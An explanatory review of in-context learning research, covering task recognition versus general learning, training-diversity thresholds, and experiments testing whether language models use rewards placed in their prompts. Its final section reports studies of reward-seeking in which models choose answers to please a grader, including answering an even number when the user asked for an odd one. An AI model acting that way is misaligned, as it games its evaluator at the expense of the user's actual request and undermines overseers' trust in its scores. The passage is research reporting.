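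Larger models gained more from ORBIT, mainly in the third episode. The 14-billion-parameter model's success in the first episode fell somewhat, possibly because it used that episode to gather information. Lin and colleagues selected the best checkpoint of each size by its third-episode success, which probably inflates these results a little. Averaged over both games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model that had not been trained with ORBIT.

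The test games are more familiar than they seem. In Mastermind, as in the training game Wordle, the player finds a hidden sequence from feedback about which symbols are right and which are in the wrong place. A habit of ruling out sequences that contradict the feedback would carry over directly. Qwen3 had also almost certainly been trained on text about both test games before ORBIT began, and its prompt explains the rules and the goal. That left the code or the layout of the maze for the model to find during the test.

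The prompt also tells the model that the task stays the same across episodes and that it should use what it has learned. All three versions received this instruction, so it can't explain the differences between them. But we don't know how well ORBIT would adapt without that instruction.

ORBIT's success in Mastermind shows that the model isn't only recognising a game or a code it practised with. It doesn't establish that the model learns from reward, because the feedback after each guess is enough to find the code, even if nobody tells the model when it has won. By the definitions used here, this is adaptation to experience, and testing whether the reward contributes would require a reward intervention.

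### What a failure can mean

An agent that can learn from reward may still fail to improve on a new task if it finds no reward or doesn't understand the new inputs. Its memory may also be too short. In XLand, a recurrent network without attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier steps) failed to adapt, although it trained on the same kind of tasks as AdA. Even AdA stopped improving after 13 episodes when its training had included no more than six per lifetime. A flat curve beyond that point reflects the length of its training lifetimes rather than how new the task is.

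When an agent fails an unfamiliar task, researchers can narrow down the cause by training a copy of the agent directly on that task, as the XLand team did to scale its scores. If the copy also fails, the task may be too hard for that network, and the original agent's failure is weak evidence of how it adapts.

Researchers can also give the agent experience that it failed to find for itself. In the XLand experiments, an expert controlled AdA's body in the first episode while AdA observed, and AdA then continued alone. On the handwritten tasks, the demonstration raised AdA's median score, whatever the number of episodes, so limited exploration had been lowering its score. But AdA still scored lower than the expert after seeing a good solution, so more exploration alone would not have closed the gap.

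## How varied must training be before an agent learns new tasks instead of recognising old ones?

Researchers can also vary the training instead of the test. They train many copies of one network on different numbers of tasks, then test every copy in the same way. If copies trained on few tasks only recognise old tasks, while copies trained on many can learn new ones, the number of training tasks at which the behaviour changes shows how much variety the network needed. The most thorough experiments of this kind come from supervised learning, where the network doesn't have to explore.

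### Scrambled images

Kirsch and colleagues, who distinguish memorisation, identification and general learning, made their tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, then replaced every image x with Ax and every label y with ρ(y). Each number in Ax is a weighted sum of all the pixels, so the result no longer looks like a digit, and all the threes might now be labelled 7. They could make an unlimited number of tasks by redrawing A and ρ.

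A transformer received a sequence of labelled, scrambled images from one task and had to predict the label of the next image. After training, Kirsch and colleagues measured how much its accuracy increased from the first prediction, made without examples, to the last. They measured this gain on trained tasks with new images, on new scramblings of the digits, and on scrambled clothing images from a different dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

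| Number of training tasks | Gain on trained tasks | Gain on new scramblings | Gain on clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (memorisation) | No | No | No |
| More (identification) | Yes | No | No |
| Many (general learning) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row shows no gain because the model is already right on trained tasks from the first image and is still wrong on new tasks after the last example.

Models learned new tasks, rather than recognising old ones, only when they were trained on at least 8,192 tasks and had a large enough network. After 99 examples of a new task, a model trained on digits labelled 73.7% of digits and 62.2% of clothing images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary network that updated its weights after each of the same examples reached 70.3% and 50.8%. On scrambled colour photographs, the model's accuracy was only 19.4%. The procedure it had learned carried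 over to other kinds of image, but a hundred examples were too few for harder ones.

When Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures, how well a network learned depended more on the size of its memory than on its number of weights. Memory here means everything the network can carry from earlier examples to the next prediction. A recurrent network has to fit this into its hidden state, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the sequence. Architectures with equal memory learned about equally well, even if one had far more weights. This is probably because a network can recognise an old task while storing very little, since 13 bits are enough to identify one of 8,192 tasks, but to learn a new task it has to store information about the images and their labels.

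Training on more tasks did not always help when the amount of training was fixed. With many tasks, the loss hardly fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. This plateau lasted longer as the number of tasks grew, so some networks were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. Using the same label order in part of every batch removed the plateau, and the networks still became able to learn new tasks. A network that fails after very varied training may therefore just need to train for longer.

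### Two ideal predictors

Accuracy on new tasks shows that a model has learned something general, but not how close it is to ideal learning or ideal recognition. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem where they could calculate both ideals. Each task w and each input x is a list of eight numbers, and the target is y = w·x + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The model sees up to 16 inputs and predicts each target from its input and the earlier input-target pairs. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on those, with new inputs and noise every time.

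The first ideal predictor considers only the M training tasks. It gives task i the weight

pᵢ ∝ exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²)

and predicts with the weighted average ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ. The weights are the posterior over tasks, starting from equal probabilities. No predictor does better on the training tasks.

The second ideal predictor allows for every w that the normal distribution could produce. Its estimate is known as *ridge regression*,

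ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of their targets and I is the identity matrix. No predictor does better on new tasks.

With lists of one number instead of eight, w is the slope of a line, and ridge regression estimates it as Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). Suppose the training slopes are 1 and −1, and every example happens to have x = 1 and no noise. The two predictors estimate the slope as follows.

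| True slope | Examples | Training tasks only | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (trained) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 (new) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The first predictor is faster on a trained slope but never gets past 1 on the new slope. Similarly, an agent that considers only tasks A and B never comes to prefer arm 3.

To place a trained model between the two, Raventós and colleagues gave it the same examples and computed

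Δ = average of (1/KD) Σₖ (f(Sₖ) − ŷₖ)²

where f(Sₖ) is the model's k-th prediction, ŷₖ is the ideal predictor's, K is the number of predictions and D is the length of w. They did this once for each ideal. Since both ideals follow Bayes' rule and differ only in which tasks they consider possible, the two distances show which range of tasks the model behaves as if it expected. This gets around the objection that all learning is recognition from some list, because the list in question is now a particular one.

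### Where the change happens

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first predictor, so it did very well on trained tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the first predictor, but its training loss was higher than it could have been.

To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks the same and trained on more sequences from each. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training pushed the model towards memorising them, as one would expect. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it brought the model closer to ridge regression instead.

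At that number of tasks, the first predictor was still much worse on new tasks than ridge regression, so the model wasn't succeeding merely because every new task closely resembled a trained one. Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks halfway between two trained ones. On these, a model trained on 32 tasks did no better than the first predictor, one trained on 1,024 did better, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. To check whether the model was just storing its trained tasks imprecisely, they gave the first predictor a blurred version of each task, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat it at intermediate task counts.

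The threshold number of training tasks depends on the problem and the network. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, a slow rise compared with the exponential growth in the space of possible tasks. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold.

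This last result seems to conflict with Kirsch and colleagues, who found general learning only in large enough networks. I think both can be true, because a network needs a certain size to carry out a general procedure, and capacity beyond that makes it easier to store the training tasks instead.

### Recognition that comes back

The number of training steps matters as well as the number of tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression, classification and urn problems. In the urn problem, each task is an urn with a fixed mix of ball types, and the model predicts the next ball from those already drawn. If there are two types and one has come up k times in n draws, the ideal predictor for new urns gives that type a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of coming up next. The reward learner in the slot-machine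 example uses the same formula for each arm.

They combined the two distances into one number. If h is the model, M the predictor for the training tasks and G the predictor for the whole range,

d_rel = (r + 1)/2, with r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)

A model identical to G scores 0 and a model identical to M scores 1. In the slope example, M predicts 1.00 and G predicts 1.60 after one example from the new slope. A model that predicts 1.45 is 0.45 from M and 0.15 from G, so r is −0.5 and d_rel is 0.25. A model that scores 0.5 is equally far from both, so it may lie between them or resemble neither. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the distance to each.

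At intermediate numbers of tasks, the models first came close to G and then, with more training, ended up close to M. They lost their earlier ability to handle new tasks while their training loss kept improving. More training tasks delayed this change, and the delay grew faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the order by a trade-off. The memorising solution predicts the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to contain every task. A network that favours simple solutions starts with the general one and switches to the memorising one after enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. With more tasks, the memorising solution is more complex and its predictive advantage is smaller, so the switch comes later. A mathematical version of this account, with three adjustable parameters, closely predicted the models' outputs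 throughout training.

Researchers don't yet know whether the ability to learn new tasks always fades with enough training. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformer four times longer and saw no return to memorising when the number of training tasks was above its threshold. There may be a number of tasks beyond which the ability is permanent, or the change may take even longer to appear. In either case, a result about how a network treats new tasks applies to the point in training when researchers tested it, and may not hold after further training on the same tasks.

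### Separate circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the two solutions inside a two-layer transformer. Each task was a Markov chain with ten states, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the state that follows it. They trained the transformer to predict the next state in sequences from K of these chains.

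Suppose the current state is 4. The network can predict the next state by finding every earlier 4 in the sequence and counting what came after it, which works for any chain. It can also use a summary of the whole sequence to identify which of the K chains produced it, then retrieve that chain's stored probabilities for state 4. The second method predicts well from a shorter sequence, but it is useless for a chain that the network hasn't stored.

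To find out which parts of the network affected its predictions, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks that generalised relied on different circuits from those that recognised old tasks. The second layer attended selectively to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the current state in networks that generalised, whereas in networks that recognised old tasks it spread its attention over the sequence to build the summary.

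In this small network, learning and recognising differ in mechanism as well as in results. But the mechanism can't always be inferred from behaviour alone, because Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model of the recognising circuit and found that it too could generalise with certain architectures.

Gibson and colleagues explain the effect of the number of chains, K, by two thresholds. The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are. Above the first threshold, storing the chains takes longer than this, so the network generalises first. Between the first threshold and the second, K₂, the network generalises for a while and then memorises. The time this takes grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ makes the ability to generalise last about four times as long. Above K₂, the network could no longer store the chains reliably and should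 generalise indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since no experiment can run forever, but it would account for the results of both earlier studies of regression.

### Models with exact solutions

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, reduce the transformer to one layer without its usual nonlinear step, so they can calculate its weights at every moment of training. For regression with inputs of D numbers, D(D + 1) weights affect the predictions, and each training task can change them in only one direction. If D is 20, there are 420 such weights, so with fewer than 420 tasks the data leave some combinations of them unchanged. These combinations don't affect predictions on the training examples, but they do affect predictions on new tasks. Every training example is its own task, so the model can't separate the variety of training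 from its amount.

In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) use a finite pool of nonlinear tasks and let the number of training sequences vary independently of the pool's size. They calculate one error for tasks in the pool and another for new tasks. Their formulas rely on a physics method that is not mathematically rigorous, but simulations matched them closely. In one of their two network designs, the pool affects the trained weights only through an average over its tasks. As the pool grows, this average approaches the average over the whole range of tasks, and the two errors become equal.

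When these one-layer models memorise, they adapt to the overall spread of the training tasks and store no separate entry for any single task. Gibson and colleagues found something different, a recognising circuit that needs two layers. The formulas help explain why variety matters, but they probably leave out the kind of recognition that most resembles looking a task up in a list.

### Coverage

In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, even a short list of tasks was drawn from the whole range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, restricted the range instead. Their tasks are directions in ten-dimensional space, and they trained only on directions within an angle φ of a fixed one, so a φ of 180° includes every direction. They drew a new task for each training sequence, so the number of tasks was unlimited.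 The slot-machine equivalent would be training in which the payout rates of arms 1 and 2 vary endlessly but arm 3 is always bad.

Even with an unlimited number of training tasks, the transformers did worse on new tasks outside the training range than inside it when that range was no wider than about 120°. With a wider range, they did about equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the centre of the range. When the targets contained noise, this change happened at about 135°.

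The required coverage is broader than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, and over 99% lie within 135°, so the training range included nearly all possible directions. Still, at the 120° threshold, the farthest test tasks were almost 60° from any training task, so the models had to do more than reuse the solution to a nearby training task. An ideal Bayesian predictor for the training range could not have solved these test tasks, because it assigns zero probability to directions outside that range.

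With few examples, the narrowly trained models made better predictions on tasks inside their range than ordinary least squares, the standard general method, because they had fewer possibilities to rule out.

In a further experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers, varying the angle and the number of training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Some handled only the tasks they had trained on, some also handled new tasks within the training range, and some handled tasks outside that range too. Testing only on new tasks from the training range would not have distinguished the last two groups.

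### Acting agents

There is little evidence about agents that choose their own actions. Most experiments in Dark Room use a single division into training and test goals, with 80 to 90% of the goals in training. These include the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the noise experiments by Zisman and colleagues, and those in the more recent *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026). Each tests only one level of coverage, and that level is always high. An agent that searches only the 65 training goals and one that searches all 81 goals will visit mostly the same cells, so these experiments distinguish them poorly.

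Lee and colleagues compared trained and new goals, and their transformer performed about equally well on both. They also made a version of Dark Room with a fixed goal, in which the five actions can be assigned to the agent's buttons in 120 ways. On 20 assignments it had not trained on, the transformer found the best policy every time from a record of 100 steps. These results count against pure task identification at that level of variety, but they don't show how much variety the transformer needed.

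Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, varied the number of Dark Room goals while keeping the number of learning histories at 1,000. They compared ordinary algorithm distillation with a version that has a built-in layer for finding earlier matches in the record, which is the central operation of the generalising circuit in Gibson and colleagues. Neither version generalised from 10 goals. With 60 goals, both could, but finding a good model took just over 20 random choices of training settings for the modified version and more than 400 for the ordinary one. A run may therefore fail because of its training settings rather than because it had too few goals.

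The numerical thresholds from supervised learning evidently don't apply to these experiments. The Dark Room had only 80 possible goals, and a model trained on 60 of them could generalise, probably because a single reward is enough to identify the task.

Dark Key-to-Door has about 6,500 tasks, so training can cover a much smaller share of them. After training on 100 tasks, the modified version of algorithm distillation came close to the best possible results on 100 others, while the ordinary version struggled. The training tasks were under 2% of the total, but 100 randomly placed keys would occupy about 58 of the 81 cells, so most locations were familiar and mainly the combinations of key and door locations were new. The original experiment by Laskin and colleagues used about 2,000 tasks, but it also used 204.8 million steps of training data rather than 7.5 million, so comparing the two mixes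 the effects of fewer tasks and less data.

These experiments can't reveal an identification phase, because they tested the models only on unseen goals. A model that recognised all its training goals would look the same as one that had learned nothing. Every run also stopped after 10,000 training steps, so we don't know whether the ability to generalise would have faded later.

*Vintix* (2025) trained one model on 87 tasks, many of them for robot arms and hands. The model improved by trial and error on some new tasks, but performed at chance level when picking an object from a bin and below chance when handling a kettle. *OmniRL* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on hundreds of thousands of randomly generated tasks. The two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of variety. Researchers could study that effect by training the same model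 on subsets of different sizes from *XLand-100b*, which provides complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 grid-world tasks.

Researchers could run a more exact test with slot machines. They could draw M machines whose arms have random payout rates, train an agent on those machines alone, and compare its choices with those of two ideal players, one that considers only the M machines and one that allows for any rates. The test would be more exact because both ideal players' choices are easy to calculate. At each comparison, all three would need the same record of pulls and payouts. Otherwise, the agent might differ from an ideal player simply because it had seen different results.

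## Do language models learn from rewards placed in their context?

Comparing an agent with ideal players requires a list of the tasks it trained on, and nobody can make such a list for a language model. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. These documents cover countless tasks, so researchers can rarely be sure that a task is new to the model.

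The prompt usually states the goal in words, so the model has a goal input before it sees any reward. Suppose the prompt asks for a program that sorts names, and the model's first program passes half of the tests. The context now contains the request, the program and the text "Reward: 0.5". The second program may be better because the score showed that something was wrong. But the model might also have found the mistake without the score, by rereading its code, or the failed program might have helped it recognise a standard exercise from pretraining. Goal-following, task identification and reward-driven adaptation can all contribute to the same improvement.

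### Slot machines described in words

A slot machine removes much of this ambiguity, because a list of pulls without payouts doesn't show which arm is good. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested language models on machines with two, three and five arms. Models given only a broad objective often settled early on a poor arm. Explicitly telling them to explore lowered regret considerably, with GPT-4 doing best.

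A model that settles early can still be responding to rewards. If it happens to get a payout from arm 2 in task A and then stays there, it has responded to a reward, but too hastily. The instruction may have helped because the model tried more arms and so had better evidence to learn from, rather than because it became better at learning. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that language models in other bandit studies often needed extra help and still did worse than standard algorithms.

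### Task recognition and task learning

Researchers had already faced the same question with labelled examples in place of rewards. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished two ways in which examples in a prompt can help. In *task recognition*, the model works out from the inputs and labels what kind of task it faces, then applies what it knows from pretraining. In *task learning*, it picks up a new rule that connects inputs to labels. A model that only recognises tasks doesn't use the information about which label belongs to which input, so

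p(y | x, input-label pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

where x is the new input and y the predicted label.

They separated recognizing a task from learning it by changing the labels. With film reviews, the ordinary prompt labels each review correctly as positive or negative. In a second prompt, the labels are random, so "The movie is great" may be labeled "negative", and the model can only recognize the task. A third replaces the correct labels with symbols, such as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and gives no other hint about the task. The assignment of symbols changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to learn it from the examples.

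Pan and colleagues ran all three prompts on 16 classification datasets and three families of models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Accuracy with random labels hardly depended on model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. Accuracy with symbols rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct ordinary labels.

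Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition. For example, there are only two ways to assign 0 and 1 to positive and negative film reviews, so a model that recognises reviews needs just one more bit of information to tell which applies, as an agent does when it chooses between tasks A and B.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through the pretraining of several models. One ability often improved while the other got worse from one saved version of a model to the next, which they interpret as competition. I don't find this pattern very strong evidence that the abilities are separate, because two scores that fluctuate independently will also move in opposite directions up to half the time.

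### From labels to rewards

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turns classification into a task with rewards instead of labels. In one dataset, the model reads a bank customer's question and picks one of 77 categories. A program then gives written feedback on whether the answer was right, and the next question follows. The context grows with the model's past answers, and the only correct answers in it are ones the model gave.

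With the best method, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the rewards, accuracy barely improved. Because the improvement depended on the rewards, this looks like a clear case of reward-driven adaptation.

In the best methods, however, the program kept only the correct answers, so every reward in the context was the same. The model could learn from these answers as it would from ordinary labelled examples, without using the rewards. The program and the model together adapted to reward, but this doesn't show that the model could tell good answers from bad ones by their rewards.

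Keeping the mistakes in the context tests that more directly. The simplest method, showing the model all its past answers with their true rewards, didn't work. When shown a random tenth of them, mistakes included, the model did learn something, though less than with correct answers alone. So the models apparently made some use of negative rewards, but poorly. Monea and colleagues describe this as a limit on learning from mistakes without explicit reasoning.

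### The case for reinforcement learning in the prompt

Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that language models can carry out reinforcement learning in their context. In their method, the model attempts a task, receives a number labelled "Reward", and tries again with its earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt. The prompt also contains an instruction either to try something completely different or to use the earlier attempts to get a higher reward. In one version these two instructions alternate, and in another the model chooses between them.

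One of the tasks was the Game of 24, where a player makes 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 played it and also produced the rewards, by rating after each step whether 24 could still be reached. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that each method solved at least once in 50 attempts.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Alternating instructions, with rewards | 90% |
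| Model chooses the instruction, with rewards | 84% |
| Independent attempts | 49% |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its answer) | 47% |
| Reflexion (the model writes down lessons from each attempt) | 44% |

In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100 with this method, compared with 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts. Another language model also rated the method's stories above those from the alternatives, and the method usually did better on competition mathematics.

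These results show that the method works, but not that the rewards are responsible. Counting problems solved at least once gives an advantage to any method that tries more varied answers, and one of the instructions is to vary the answers. Song and colleagues checked this with a version that left out the rewards and only told the model to explore. It did much worse, but it also left out the instruction to improve on earlier attempts, so either change could explain the drop.

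They also set every reward to zero, and report that performance fell when the reward was absent. But setting rewards to zero is not quite the same as removing them, because a zero marks every attempt as a failure, even the good ones. They didn't measure performance with random or inverted rewards, though random rewards would have been a useful further control.

A test with scientific abstracts gives better evidence. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to reproduce their abstracts. Its reward was the share of the real abstract that its text recovered, measured by overlapping words. After 200 attempts, the average score was 0.59. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, Self-Refine reached 0.45, and Reflexion reached 0.46.

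Here the model can't check its answer by rereading it, because it has never seen the real abstract, so the reward is its only information about which guesses were right. Length could still explain the result, because a longer text tends to recover more words, and the model may have written more as its context grew, whatever its rewards were. Running the same test with random rewards would show whether it does.

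Song and colleagues also studied Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, while the model wrote stories. They randomly labelled earlier attempts with a reward of 1 or 10, then measured how strongly each of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers attended to each attempt. Attention correlated with the label in 597 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to attempts labelled 10 and others to attempts labelled 1. The labels therefore affected the model's internal processing, but this experiment didn't measure whether they improved its next story.

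### True, flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the missing controls on a similar method. Their models also received raw records of earlier attempts, each with its reward. In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B attempted each programming problem from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times. The reward for a program was the share of tests it passed.

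The record had four versions. One showed the true rewards, one flipped them so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst, one replaced them with random values, and one left them out. For comparison, the model also made independent attempts with no record.

The model did clearly better when it saw a record of earlier attempts with their true rewards than when it made each attempt independently. But it did about as well when the rewards were random or left out, and when they were flipped, it still did much better than with independent attempts. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing earlier attempts rather than from knowing how good they were.

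The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of reward. With 40 tasks in each collection, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of true rewards over missing ones on HumanEval+ runs from −5.6 to +13.0 percentage points of tests passed. Kwon and colleagues accept that a small positive effect is possible.

In this experiment, the different versions also led to different attempts, which then entered the record. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the record always held the same five attempts and only the rewards changed. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming collections, for a total of 360 combinations of model and problem. A combination counted as reward-sensitive only if the model did better with true rewards than with no record, random rewards or flipped rewards. The table adds up the results from both collections.

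| Model | No improvement | Improved, but true rewards were not best | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| **Total** | **213** | **133** | **14** |

Only 14 combinations, or 3.9%, were reward-sensitive. I think this figure may understate how much the models respond to reward. In 213 cases there was no improvement for rewards to explain, and 14 is about one in ten of the remaining 147. But if rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would beat both random and flipped ones at least a third of the time by chance. Ties must therefore have been common, and the definition counts a tie as improvement that doesn't depend on reward. This includes problems that a model solves perfectly with any rewards,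 where no difference could show.

When the record could grow, as in the first experiment, about half of the MBPP+ problems that improved were reward-sensitive by the same definition. The share was lower in the other two benchmarks.

### Does the model repeat its best attempts?

If a model learns from rewards, it should repeat well-rewarded attempts more often and badly rewarded ones less often. Kwon and colleagues tested this by showing Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts at a programming problem and having it write 500 new programs under each condition. They counted a program as a repeat if it had the same structure as an earlier attempt, ignoring superficial differences.

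Even without a record, 16.3% of the new programs matched one of the ten attempts. This rose to 34.3% when the model saw the attempts without their rewards. The next table shows how often it repeated the worst and the best of them.

| What the model saw | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
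| Ten attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

(An appendix gives 3.6% and 2.4% for the last row, which changes the sizes but not the directions.)

Every change is in the direction expected from reinforcement learning. But even when the worst attempt was shown with a low reward, the model repeated it more than three times as often as when it saw only the problem.

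Kwon and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to each attempt, with and without that attempt in the record. For the worst one, they calculated

Δ = log π(τ | record with τ) − log π(τ | record without τ)

where τ is the attempt, π is its probability under the model, and the logarithms are averages per *token*, the small pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. Without rewards, Δ was 0.416, so seeing the attempt made each token about 1.5 times as likely. Adding a reward, true or flipped, changed Δ by at most 0.058. From this they conclude that the effect of reward is about 14% as large as the effect of showing the attempt.

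That percentage depends on the comparison. For the same attempt, Δ was 0.360 with the true reward and 0.474 with the flipped one, a difference of 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. Showing the best attempt raised its repeat rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2. The reward only weakly discouraged repeating failures, but its effect on repeating successes may not have been small.

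Changing how the record was presented had a larger effect. Putting the best attempt last raised the rate at which it was repeated from 3.0% to 13.2%, and adding five extra copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. Telling the model not to imitate earlier failures made almost no difference.

### Damaged records

Kwon and colleagues then tested what makes an earlier attempt useful by giving Qwen-3.5-9B seven kinds of record, each with ten attempts, and measuring the model's average reward. ScienceWorld scores can be negative because a serious mistake brings a large penalty.

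| Contents of the record | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from an earlier run with growing context | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same attempts with their middle parts reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Pieces of different attempts joined together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same attempts with a random token that breaks the program | 0.242 | not tested |
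| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or random code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Damaged attempts worked as well as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on an attempt's form and its relevance to the task, not on whether the attempt makes sense. This resembles the finding that random labels in a prompt do little harm. Kwon and colleagues argue that improvement from rewards in context is better understood as ordinary learning from examples.

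I would draw a narrower conclusion. A program with one stray token doesn't run, but it still shows how to solve the problem, and a reordered list of actions still names the right objects. The table also has no score for a model without a record, so we can't tell how much the intact attempts helped. Relevance to the task had a clear effect only in programming. In ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task worked about as well as attempts from an earlier run.

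### Can both papers be right?

Both papers find that a model does better when it can see its earlier attempts. Their conclusions about what the rewards contribute conflict, and several differences between the experiments could explain why.

I think the most important factor is whether the model has another way to judge its attempts. A model that can tell its code is correct may disregard a reward of zero, as a programmer would have good reason to do. In the test with unseen abstracts, the reward was the only guide. The bank questions fall in between, because the category names hint at the right answer but don't show exactly where the boundaries are. This would explain why rewards seemed to matter for abstracts and bank questions but hardly for programs. It doesn't explain every result, because a model that could judge programs well on its own should not have repeated its worst attempt more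 often than its best when shown both without rewards.

The form of the reward may matter too. Song and colleagues put a reward after each step in the Game of 24 and after individual actions in ScienceWorld, which shows where an attempt went wrong. Kwon and colleagues gave the total reward for each episode in their ScienceWorld prompt. When they replaced the numbers with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the rewards did lower performance in ScienceWorld. Models may therefore be insensitive to rewards partly because they have difficulty using bare numbers.

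Reasoning before answering may also help. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought before its program, it repeated the best attempt in 5.7% of cases and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. All of these records had true rewards, so the model may have become better at judging the programs rather than at using the rewards. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini also reasoned before answering but were no more reward-sensitive than the other models.

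Model size is another possible explanation. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and mid-range commercial models, and say that models with more than 100 billion weights remain untested. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for two of their main tasks and ran further tests on other models, the largest of which had hundreds of billions of weights. Pan and colleagues found that larger models were better at learning new rules from examples, and the same could be true of learning from rewards.

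Kwon and colleagues also limit their conclusion to raw records. Their study leaves out systems that turn experience into written lessons or skills, apart from a few comparisons with Reflexion. It also doesn't cover models trained to learn from experience in their context, as ORBIT's were. A program can still use rewards to choose what the model sees. In their tests, a record of the best attempts worked better than a record of the worst.

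The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to repeat the abstract test on a small model and a large one, with true, flipped, random and missing rewards. If random rewards worked as well as true ones even in this test, it would be hard to defend the claim that these models learn from reward.

### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

A capable model may also doubt the rewards in its prompt or recognise them as part of a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, gives this as the reason for not relying on such prompts. It describes cases in which a model was told the preference of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its output. One model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another treated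 the stated preference as a trap. A model that appears to ignore a reward in its prompt may therefore be seeking the approval of a different evaluator.

Prompts can still sometimes reveal the tendency. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

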